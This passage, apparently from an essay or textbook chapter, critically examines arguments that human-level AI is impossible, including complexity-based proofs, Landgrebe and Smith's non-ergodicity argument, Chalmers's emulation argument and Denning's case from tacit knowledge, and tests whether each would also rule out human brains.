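One of the Sikkas' own examples, multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, shows the problem. The usual method takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt has to contain both tables, so its length N is at least 2n². If n is 100, the multiplication takes a million steps, while N² is at least 400 million. By the Sikkas' formula, the model has more than enough computation. Their argument therefore gives no reason why the model couldn't get the answer right, though it might still get it wrong.

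Another example is a request to list every string of k tokens from a given set. The list is exponentially long, but each entry is easy to work out from the one before, as in counting. The Sikkas say that the model cannot even work out how many strings there are, but this takes only a short calculation. With ten tokens and strings of length six, the answer is 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million.

They also argue that one AI agent can't reliably check another's work, because checking a task generally takes at least as long as doing it. This is false for multiplying tables of numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C of two tables A and B. The checker picks a random list x of zeros and ones, multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C times x. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Twenty repetitions leave less than one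 chance in a million of missing an error, and for large tables they take far less work than the multiplication.

The Sikkas have a better case with the travelling salesperson problem, which they frame as confirming that a route through a set of cities is the shortest. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes to compare. But they get this figure by ruling out any method faster than trying every route, and an algorithm from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps. Human dispatchers don't compare every route either, so a machine could match them without doing so.

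### Longer reasoning and outside tools

The limit applies to each token, but a model can write many tokens. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Sikka and Sikka say they don't believe this overcomes the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each step is still as limited as before. But a limit on each step doesn't limit what many steps can do together, since a Turing machine can compute anything computable if it has enough steps, even though it does almost nothing in each one.

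Their other reason is that models are allowed too few tokens for many complex tasks. They cite an experiment by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzle became complex enough. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take at least 1,048,575 moves, so a model that has to write out every move may well run out of tokens. This limitation is real but practical, since a developer can allow more tokens.

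A model can also avoid writing out the moves by using a tool. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of discs. If the model writes the code and an ordinary computer runs it, the limit on computation per token no longer matters. The model still has to write correct code, but the Sikkas' theorem gives no reason to think it can't.

Vishal Sikka accepts this. Futurism quotes him as telling *Wired* that a "pure LLM" has an inherent limitation, but that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". Futurism also notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed. The paper mentions such composite systems and says that several models working together can obviously do more than one. Its theorem nevertheless covers "an LLM-based agent" as well as a model on its own. Agents commonly run code and call other software, and by Sikka's account those additions can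 overcome the limit.

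## Checking an argument from physics: complex systems that cannot be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that human-level AI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". They base their argument on the kind of physical system that people are. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and their October 2026 paper defends it. The argument has four steps.

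1. Human intelligence is something that a complex system does, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically, and nobody can obtain a mathematical model that captures such behaviour adequately.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can ever have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a machine a logic system, not a complex one, if explicit equations capture its behaviour, however many parts it has. In a review of their book, the philosopher Simon (2023) lists seven features that they find in complex systems. The elements of such a system change over time, and different kinds of element play different roles. Several basic physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences at the start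 can become large ones later. The seventh feature is non-ergodicity, which Landgrebe and Smith treat as the formal core of the argument in their 2026 paper.

Landgrebe and Smith don't deny that computers can model parts of a complex system. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare such partial models to a weather forecast, which imitates the actual weather up to a point.

### Two ways of taking an average

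The physicist Ole Peters explains ergodicity as a matter of two averages. One is the average over time in a single case, and the other is the average over many cases at one moment. If x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on are successive measurements of a single case, the process is ergodic for that quantity when

(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>T</sub>) / T → E[x] as T grows,

where E[x] is the average over all the cases that might have occurred. Dice are ergodic, because one die rolled a million times gives about the same average as a million dice rolled once. In a non-ergodic process, the average over time may depend on which case one happens to be following, or may not settle down at all.

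Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But anyone who plays for a long time wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%.

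Suppose four players start with £100 each and between them get the four possible results of two rounds. They end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about £13,000, but the typical player has 52 pence. The difference comes from a few players who win enormous amounts. Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports that three researchers reject the conclusions about economics that Peters draws from his theory, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

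This gamble is non-ergodic and very easy to learn. Anyone who watches a hundred rounds will see two factors, each coming up about half the time, and there is nothing more to know about the rules. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example is simple and "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its regularity. If so, those systems are hard to model because they are irregular, and a process can be non-ergodic without being irregular.

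### Learning a non-ergodic process

The same is true of prediction. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one of which lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it forever. The average over the two coins is 50% heads, but the long-run average for the chosen coin is either 20% or 80%, so the process is non-ergodic.

A learner who knows this much, but not which coin it is, starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After seven heads and three tails, the odds are 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256 to 1, in favour of the 80% coin, and the learner puts the chance of another head at 79.8%. Someone who already knew it was the 80% coin would say 80%. After twenty tosses, the learner will favour the right coin more than 99% of the time.

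Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, proved a much more general result. Their theorem covers every process that has a finite number of possible outcomes and is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. If such a process isn't ergodic, it is a mixture like the bag of coins. One ergodic process is chosen at random at the start, and the observer sees only that one. A learner who begins with the right description of the mixture, and updates it by the rules of probability, eventually predicts the near future almost as well as if someone had told him which process it was. He may still go wrong at rare times, and the theorem doesn't say how long learning takes.

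Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, show that if a certain number of examples is enough to learn whichever process chance might pick, the same number is enough to learn the mixture. This holds only if the aim is to predict how the present case will continue. A learner who wanted the average over all the cases might never get it, because if the coins' biases were unknown, tossing one forever would reveal nothing about the one left in the bag. But a doctor or a lawyer has to deal with the world she is in, and so would a machine that replaced her. Shalizi and Kontorovich add that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had used similar reasoning to argue that weather forecasters don't need a full model of the weather's dynamics.

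### When the data change

Those theorems don't apply if the probabilities themselves change, and Landgrebe and Smith think that in human life they always do. They call the distribution of the training data D<sub>0</sub> and that of the data a model meets in use D<sub>1</sub>. If the process is non-ergodic, they write, then

D<sub>1</sub> ∪ D<sub>0</sub> ≠ D<sub>0</sub>,

which seems to mean that the model will meet things its training data didn't cover.

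However, this is a different property from non-ergodicity, and a process can have either without the other. The coin from the bag is non-ergodic, but its probabilities are the same after training as before. If a hidden mechanism swapped the two coins at random, about once in a thousand tosses, the process would be ergodic, because every run would eventually average 50% heads. But a learner who trained on the first 200 tosses and then stopped learning could do badly. If he had learned to bet on heads, he would be right 80% of the time until the next swap and 20% after it.

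Being stirred or heated doesn't make a system non-ergodic either. Landgrebe and Smith say the particles in a bottle of water stop behaving ergodically when someone shakes it. But the mathematicians Martin Hairer and Jonathan Mattingly proved in 2006 that a standard model of a two-dimensional fluid is ergodic when random forces keep it moving.

So the argument depends on the change in the data, and it would be clearer without ergodicity. Such changes are a real problem for machines, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that low error in training guarantees nothing once the data have changed. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a machine will fail. In the example with the swapped coins, a learner who always went by the last twenty tosses would recover soon after each swap and be right nearly 80% of the time overall. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no machine, including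 one that keeps learning, can adapt to changes as well as people do. They do ask whether learning systems can stay reliable while the data keep changing, and they "remain confident" that it can't be done, but they don't prove it.

### Simulating the brain

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that neural networks can represent almost anything. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith accept that what a network can represent is not the obstacle. They answer, correctly, that the theorems don't guarantee that training will find the right network. They also point out that the theorems assume a fixed function, whereas in their view the relation between situations and intelligent responses keeps changing.

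Another reply appeals to physics. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle states that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch needed to introduce a universal quantum computer for this, because an ordinary Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a quantum computer could in theory simulate it.

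Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is only a conjecture, and also that a simulation needs equations and starting conditions. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system after a time t comes from applying

U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>

to its state at the start, where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and so determines how it develops. For a brain, somebody would have to specify H and the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They say that nobody can obtain this. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, and wouldn't be able to predict an open environment.

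Nobody is going to measure the state of every particle in a living brain, so this is a good argument against copying a particular person that way. Human-level AI doesn't require such a copy, though. Simon distinguishes imitating one particular system from making another of the same type. Meteorologists can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Simon admits that somebody still has to show that a machine can imitate human intelligence in this looser way.

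The point about one course of events is weaker. A simulated accountant who worked as well as a real one would count as human-level in accountancy, even if neither could predict the economy. An employer also gets only one course of events from a human accountant.

In these replies, Landgrebe and Smith concede that their view is compatible with simulation in principle. They say they don't claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known, only that people can't obtain a model of those dynamics. This is a claim of practical impossibility, which is much weaker than the mathematical impossibility that the book announces.

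### Rapaport's two kinds of "cannot"

The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, pressed this point in a review of the book. The review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), separates an "epistemic cannot" (nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (no such method can exist). Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the logical one, and give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. But they offer no comparable proof, and Rapaport finds that their evidence is about "any existing form of mathematics" or "any known type of mathematical model".

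The book accepts that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but says that leaders in the field have ruled out the kind of revolution needed to model complex systems. By Rapaport's account, those leaders are the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Their opinion is evidence that the problem is very hard, but eminent scientists have been wrong about such things before. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. Since the calculus was in fact invented, his claim is only a forecast that such a revolution is unlikely.

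The book also compares human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. Well-tested laws of physics rule out every design for such a machine, but Landgrebe and Smith's survey covers only known mathematical models.

The word "complex" raises a further difficulty. Rapaport notes that the book at one point describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. By that definition, the second step of the argument is true almost automatically, but nobody has shown that the brain is complex in this sense. If "complex" instead means having the seven features, the brain may well qualify, but the second step then needs a proof. Simon isn't sure that the brain has all seven, because researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain.

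### Whether a model has to be perfect

Rapaport's other main objection is that a machine may not need a perfect model. The book says that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. But human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. More generally, every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of the gas is doing, and the information would only get in the way.

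Landgrebe and Smith deny that they asked for perfection. They say that mathematics can't capture, at any level of exactness, even how a parrot masters a new situation while looking for food. Their book does say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks, so Rapaport had some reason to read them as he did. Simon, however, takes the book to require only that a model be accurate enough for its task. Their claim is more reasonable on that reading, but they can't establish it by a general argument about complex systems. They would have to show how accurate a model must be for each kind of work, and that no obtainable model is that accurate.

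Simon applies similar reasoning to the world outside the brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and that a machine could do so only with adequate models of them. But people themselves have only rough and often mistaken models. A machine could use rough models too, if they are enough for coping. If they aren't, people don't cope with these systems either, and a machine wouldn't have to in order to match them.

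The third step of the argument has a more serious fault. Every program is a mathematical object, so in one sense a computer does run only mathematical models, but a program doesn't have to be a model of a person. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers and gets the same answer as a clerk without containing any description of how the clerk's brain works. Rapaport calls getting the same results simulation, and getting them in exactly the same way emulation. Even if nobody can ever emulate the brain, it doesn't follow that nobody can write a program that gets the same results.

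Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence needs the whole system, pointing out that even a partial disturbance, such as being drunk, impairs the brain. This suggests that a brain needs most of its parts in working order, as a petrol engine does. But an electric motor does the same work with none of a petrol engine's parts, so something without a brain's parts might still be intelligent.

### Uses that nobody can list

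The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reach a related conclusion in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent meets in pursuing its goals. An engine block is part of a car, but it can also be used as a paperweight or to crack coconuts. Roli and his colleagues argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is around and what the user wants, and no rule leads from one use to the next. They infer that an algorithm can't deal with new affordances, since it can only work with possibilities that someone has already defined. They say organisms can, because they have to keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own. They conclude that AI research in its present algorithmic form can't achieve true AGI, which is a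 narrower claim than that no machine could ever have it.

A critic can accept that the list is impossible and still reject the inference. Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a short program can produce sentences that no one has written before. Roli and his colleagues could answer that such a program only recombines a fixed vocabulary, while a new use may depend on a property that the programmer never thought to include. For example, a robot whose only information about engine blocks was their price and the cars they fit would never work out that one could be used to crack coconuts.

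That does limit a badly equipped robot. But a robot with cameras, a general way of representing shape and hardness, and the ability to try things out could discover that a hard corner breaks a shell, even if nobody had told it that engine blocks are good for this. It would miss many other uses, but people do too, and to match them it only has to find useful ones about as often as they do. It is also unclear why the robot would need goals of its own, since someone who wanted a coconut opened could give it that goal.

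Rapaport's complaint about Landgrebe and Smith applies here too, because showing that one method can't work doesn't show that every method fails. People can also observe whether machines can find uses that their makers never described, but for the observation to count, supporters of the argument would have to say beforehand what they would accept as a new use.

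## Checking whether the argument also rules out human brains

Finding the faulty step in something like the Ingenia theorem takes time and some mathematics. A quicker test is to ask whether the argument would also rule out human brains. If physicalism is true, brains do human-level intellectual work by physical processes alone, so an argument that no physical system can do such work must contain a mistake, even if nobody can say where. Guerzhoy used the same kind of test when he pointed out that the Ingenia proof would also rule out learning to classify ImageNet, which a machine had already done.

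### Putting the brain in the machine's place

The test is to write out the argument's premises, replace "machine" with "brain" and "training" with "evolution and childhood", and see which premises still hold. If they all seem as true of brains as of machines, at least one is false, because the conclusion is false of brains. If a premise fails for brains, the argument depends on a difference between brains and machines, and its author has to show that this difference is real and matters.

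Suppose someone argues that a computer can't have an original idea because it only follows fixed laws. Brain cells follow the laws of physics and chemistry, so by the same reasoning nobody has ever had an original idea. A physicalist has to conclude that a thing can follow fixed laws and still be original. Someone else might argue that a language model can't know how a peach feels because it learns only from text. That argument doesn't rule out brains, because children handle peaches, but it may be wrong for some other reason.

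The table applies the test to the three arguments in the previous sections.

| Argument | Premise that fails for brains | What its supporters must then defend |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | A single formal system produces everything that the thinker can prove. | Brains do something that no computer can reproduce. |
| Complexity (the Ingenia theorem) | The learning method has to work on any data, including data that have nothing to do with people. | Machines have to meet this requirement although children don't. |
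| Complex systems | The system works by running a mathematical model that somebody has obtained. | A computer needs an adequate model of a human being to do human work. |

None of the three arguments directly rules out human brains, but supporters of each have to accept an awkward claim to avoid that conclusion. Penrose accepts that the brain uses a process no computer can simulate, and he expects that process to come from physics nobody has worked out yet.

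Childhood is a problem for the Ingenia theorem. A child learns to behave like a person in about twenty years, partly by watching other people. She can do this because she starts with a brain that suits the task, and she would do badly on arbitrary strings of digits. If she doesn't have to cope with arbitrary data, it is hard to see why a machine should. A defender could answer that evolution gave her a starting point that engineers will never find. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, which is less than 800 megabytes, so what she inherits isn't enormous, though it may still have been very hard to find.

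Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But evolution and childhood do prepare the brain. People who grew up before smartphones learned to use them, with brains that evolved long before telephones. If learning from the past could never equip a system for changed conditions, people couldn't have done this either. So this part of their argument also rules out human brains, unless they can name something that lets brains cope and that no machine could have.

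### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy has a version of the test for arguments from intractability. Suppose that, if P does not equal NP, producing organisms with human-level language is an intractable problem. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced such organisms by a physical process. He concludes that one of two things must be true:

- P equals NP, so problems that seem intractable have quick solutions after all.
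- An exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived. If only one design in 2<sup>1000</sup> produced human-level language, and each creature were a random try, the chance of success in 10<sup>40</sup> tries would be about 1 in 10<sup>261</sup>. But evolution keeps small improvements and builds on them rather than trying designs at random. If small improvements led all the way to human language, then producing it was not an intractable problem.

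Guerzhoy grants that a physicalist can consistently believe in both the intractability and the lucky event. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, since some computer scientists do. He therefore suggests that assuming P ≠ NP in an argument against language models may beg the question.

The easiest way to escape the dilemma is to deny that the problem was intractable. A sceptic could also reply that evolution solved only one case of the problem, which might have been easy even if the general problem is hard. This doesn't help the sceptic much, because a case that was easy for evolution might also be easy for engineers.

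### Whether evolution was lucky

Our existence is weak evidence against the claim that intelligence was exponentially unlikely to evolve, as Shulman and Bostrom explain. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets that have life. Everyone who wonders how likely that was will still live on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that anyone able to examine the evidence would find the same thing, however rarely intelligence evolves.

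Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In an example Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Before she sees her room number, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. If she then finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms, she should favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% after tails.

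The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist. She should therefore favour tails by 100 to 1 at first, and consider heads and tails equally likely once she knows her room number. Unlike self-sampling alone, this reasoning would make someone almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since easy evolution would produce far more observers.

Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows are only distantly related to either, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We would still exist even if octopuses and crows were stupid, so their abilities suggest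 that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to tool use without extraordinary luck.

But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so they don't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve. They also don't show how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under self-sampling, intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but the evidence rules out many of the ways it could be. In any case, engineers have an advantage evolution lacked, because they can study a finished brain.

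### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses the brain to argue that human-level AI will come. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
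3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost empty. But he admits the boundary is blurred. If emulation turned out to cost more than the world could afford, a critic would say we never had the capacity, while a supporter could call the shortage a defeater.

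Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every organ, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. He acknowledges that someone might think a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways nobody can emulate. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't regard the matter as settled. He defends the third premise by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside the question of whether an emulation would really understand anything.

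The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers bases it on the claim that we can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and on the steady progress of science. The claim about simulation is plausible but unproved, and Landgrebe and Smith would reply that nobody can get the data needed to set up such a simulation. Chalmers can avoid part of Penrose's objection because his own argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some non-computable quantum process, people might build a device that uses the same process.

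His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence with no intelligence or foresight, so people should be able to do it too, probably much faster. He adds that evolution must have done it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which excludes divine help and extraordinary luck. He admits that evolution may have needed a history too complicated for us to duplicate.

Repeating that history on a computer would take an impractical amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. (The figures they list actually give about 10<sup>34</sup> for the low end.) The fastest computer when they wrote managed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of the work, since evolution also produced things unrelated to intelligence, like resistance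 to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>. So the evolutionary argument depends on people finding a much better method than evolution's, and evolution's success doesn't guarantee that they will.

### How much computing a brain does

Emulating one brain would take far less computing than repeating evolution. The size of the difference depends on how much detail about each neuron must be simulated, which nobody knows. The table uses Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing needed to simulate one neuron, which come from a 2008 study of brain emulation, and multiplies them by 10<sup>11</sup>, slightly more than the number of neurons in a human brain.

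| What the simulation includes | Operations a second for each neuron | For a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, not individual ones | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Neurons divided into many separate compartments | about 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | about 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> |

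In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on a slightly different question: how much computing power is enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough with the right software, and put the chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. A single high-end AI chip from 2022 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. If Carlsmith is roughly right, the computing power needed to run the software is not the obstacle to human-level AI. His estimate doesn't cover what it would take to find or train that software.

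Later research gives some reason not to rely on the simplest models of neurons. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues reported that reproducing the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron took an artificial neural network with five to eight layers. This complexity matters a great deal for copying a brain, but perhaps less for matching what a brain can do, since much of what a neuron does may not be needed for the task.

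### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

Brain emulation is still far from the human scale. In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Decades later, nobody had reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour from it. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how the connections change as the animal learns.

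In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple computer model based on it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to tastes. The following year, another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. This progress supports Chalmers's view that emulation is possible in principle. It gives little reason to expect a human emulation soon, though human-level AI may not need one.

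### What the existence of brains leaves open

If physicalism is true, brains show that matter can be arranged to do human-level intellectual work. An exact copy of a brain, assembled atom by atom, would then do the same work, and it would be an artefact. This is a strong reason to reject the claim that no artefact can match people, but it doesn't show that people will ever be able to build one that does. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but no commercial power station runs on fusion yet.

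Human brains also don't show that a digital computer would be enough for human-level AI, since the brain might rely on something that such a computer can't reproduce. They are even weaker evidence that a machine could learn everything it needs from text, because children learn to talk while they look at things, handle them and get answers from other people.

Van Rooij and colleagues rely on the distinction between possible in principle and feasible in practice. They accept that a program for human thought exists, but they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The distinction is sound, and the existence of brains can't refute a claim about what engineers will achieve. But such a claim needs its own support, which the Ingenia theorem doesn't provide.

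As strict materialists, Landgrebe and Smith can also accept that brains are physical. On their view, a brain works without a mathematical model of itself, just as a river flows without equations, but a computer would need a model of the brain that nobody can obtain. This explains how brains could be intelligent when computers can't be, but it applies only to computers. If a brain copes with the world because it is a complex system, an artificial complex system, perhaps one grown from living cells, might cope as well. Landgrebe and Smith could refuse to call that system a machine, but then their claim that no machine will ever have human-level intelligence would not exclude it.

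Some philosophers and biologists tie intelligence more closely to life, holding that thinking is part of how an organism keeps itself alive and that things matter to it because it can die. Roli and his colleagues argued on similar grounds that organisms, unlike algorithms, can find new uses for things. These views don't rule out human brains, because human brains belong to living bodies.

Supporters of such views still have to show that being alive is necessary for human-level intellectual work. It isn't enough that every known human-level intelligence is alive. Before people built balloons and gliders, only birds, bats and insects could stay in the air for long, yet flight didn't require life. Life is more plausibly necessary for caring about an outcome than for drafting a contract or finding a proof. And if intelligence did require a living body, people might one day make an artificial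 one.

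## Judging an informal case

Most people who doubt that machines will match humans argue informally. They point to something machines do badly, explain why, and conclude that machines will always do it badly. A reader can't check such an argument line by line, the way Guerzhoy checked the Ingenia proof, but can still work out what it predicts and what it assumes.

### Turning an argument into a prediction

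Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, describe a method for judging informal arguments and try it on five well-known cases. They count any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, including a claim that something is impossible. The first step is to restate the argument as a claim that some observation could refute, without weakening or strengthening it to suit one's own views. The second is to look for the author's unstated assumptions. The third is to consult the evidence, which they prefer to anyone's opinion. The reader has to trust the author's judgement only on questions these steps leave open.

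The first step can greatly reduce what an argument establishes. Bruce Edmonds used the no-free-lunch theorems to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a program could still outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever meet, so the argument predicts almost nothing.

The author's expertise is also not a strong reason to accept an informal case. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict the future of AI have neither advantage. In a collection of 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012, the experts' dates were scattered about as widely as everyone else's. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This is a reason to be wary of people who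 are confident that human-level AI will arrive, as well as people who are confident that it won't.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field of AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that skilled people see what matters in a situation without applying rules to facts, and usually without knowing how they do it. He also argued that a rule for interpreting a sentence works only in certain contexts, and that a rule for recognising the context would itself work only in certain contexts.

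Armstrong and colleagues find Dreyfus's 1965 paper astonishingly prescient. Dreyfus saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people recognise objects by unconscious processes. He also noticed that AI research tended to go from early success to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. Yet anyone judging by credentials would have believed the wrong side, because Dreyfus was an outsider with no special knowledge of computers. Ten years earlier, four of the best-qualified people in the world had proposed the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They expected significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in one summer, and they were badly wrong.

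But Dreyfus went further than his evidence. He concluded that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues note that by 2014 ordinary digital computers could beat everyone at chess and translate most passages understandably. Dreyfus had described the weaknesses of the programs of his day very well, but he didn't foresee that researchers would find other methods.

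Peter Denning's case in *Turing's Mistake* (2027) is a descendant of this one. It concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but can't express in words or in any other symbols that a machine could process. The publisher's summary, Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds:

- common sense
- everyday interaction with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
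- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's main evidence about common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows. After forty years it had 25 million entries, and Denning says even these weren't enough to make expert systems into experts. He calls the general difficulty the representation problem. A computer can work only on what someone has encoded in a physical form it can process, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode.

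Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Human-level work depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into words or symbols.
3. A machine can acquire knowledge only if someone first puts that knowledge into words or symbols.
4. Therefore no machine can do human-level work.

The first two premises are plausible, and Cyc is decent evidence for the second. The third was true of Cyc and most of the programs Dreyfus criticised, but it isn't true of machines that learn from examples. Nobody can state rules that tell every handwritten 4 from every handwritten 9, but neural networks have read the figures on bank cheques since the 1990s because engineers trained them on thousands of labelled images. Someone had to turn the images into numbers, but an image of a 9 doesn't explain how to recognise one. Similarly, someone can record a violinist's sound and arm movements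 even if she can't describe what she does.

Denning knows that machines learn, but says that all five kinds of knowledge still elude them. He also says that neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to read. This concession weakens his argument, because if a network can know things that nobody put into words, then the wordlessness of human skill doesn't show that a network can't acquire something that does the same job. Denning expects the machine's version to be alien to us, and it may be, but a network that drafts contracts in an alien way could still draft good ones.

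His other reason is that a robot has no biological body, so it can't grasp how a musician feels while playing. This may well be true, but it is a claim about experience. It predicts something about performance only if we add that listeners would hear the difference, which they could test by listening to performers hidden behind a screen. Denning does make one testable prediction, that larger language models will never show thought indistinguishable from human thought, as the Turing test requires. The GPT-4.5 result counts against this if a short typed conversation is a sufficient test, though he may have something stricter in mind.

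According to the blurb for *Turing's Mistake*, tacit knowledge "can never be known by machines". But Taylor & Francis also quote Denning as admitting that how people hold such knowledge "is largely a mystery". If it is a mystery, he isn't in a position to say that no machine could hold it. Rapaport found the same unjustified step, from "we don't know how" to "nobody ever could", in Landgrebe and Smith.

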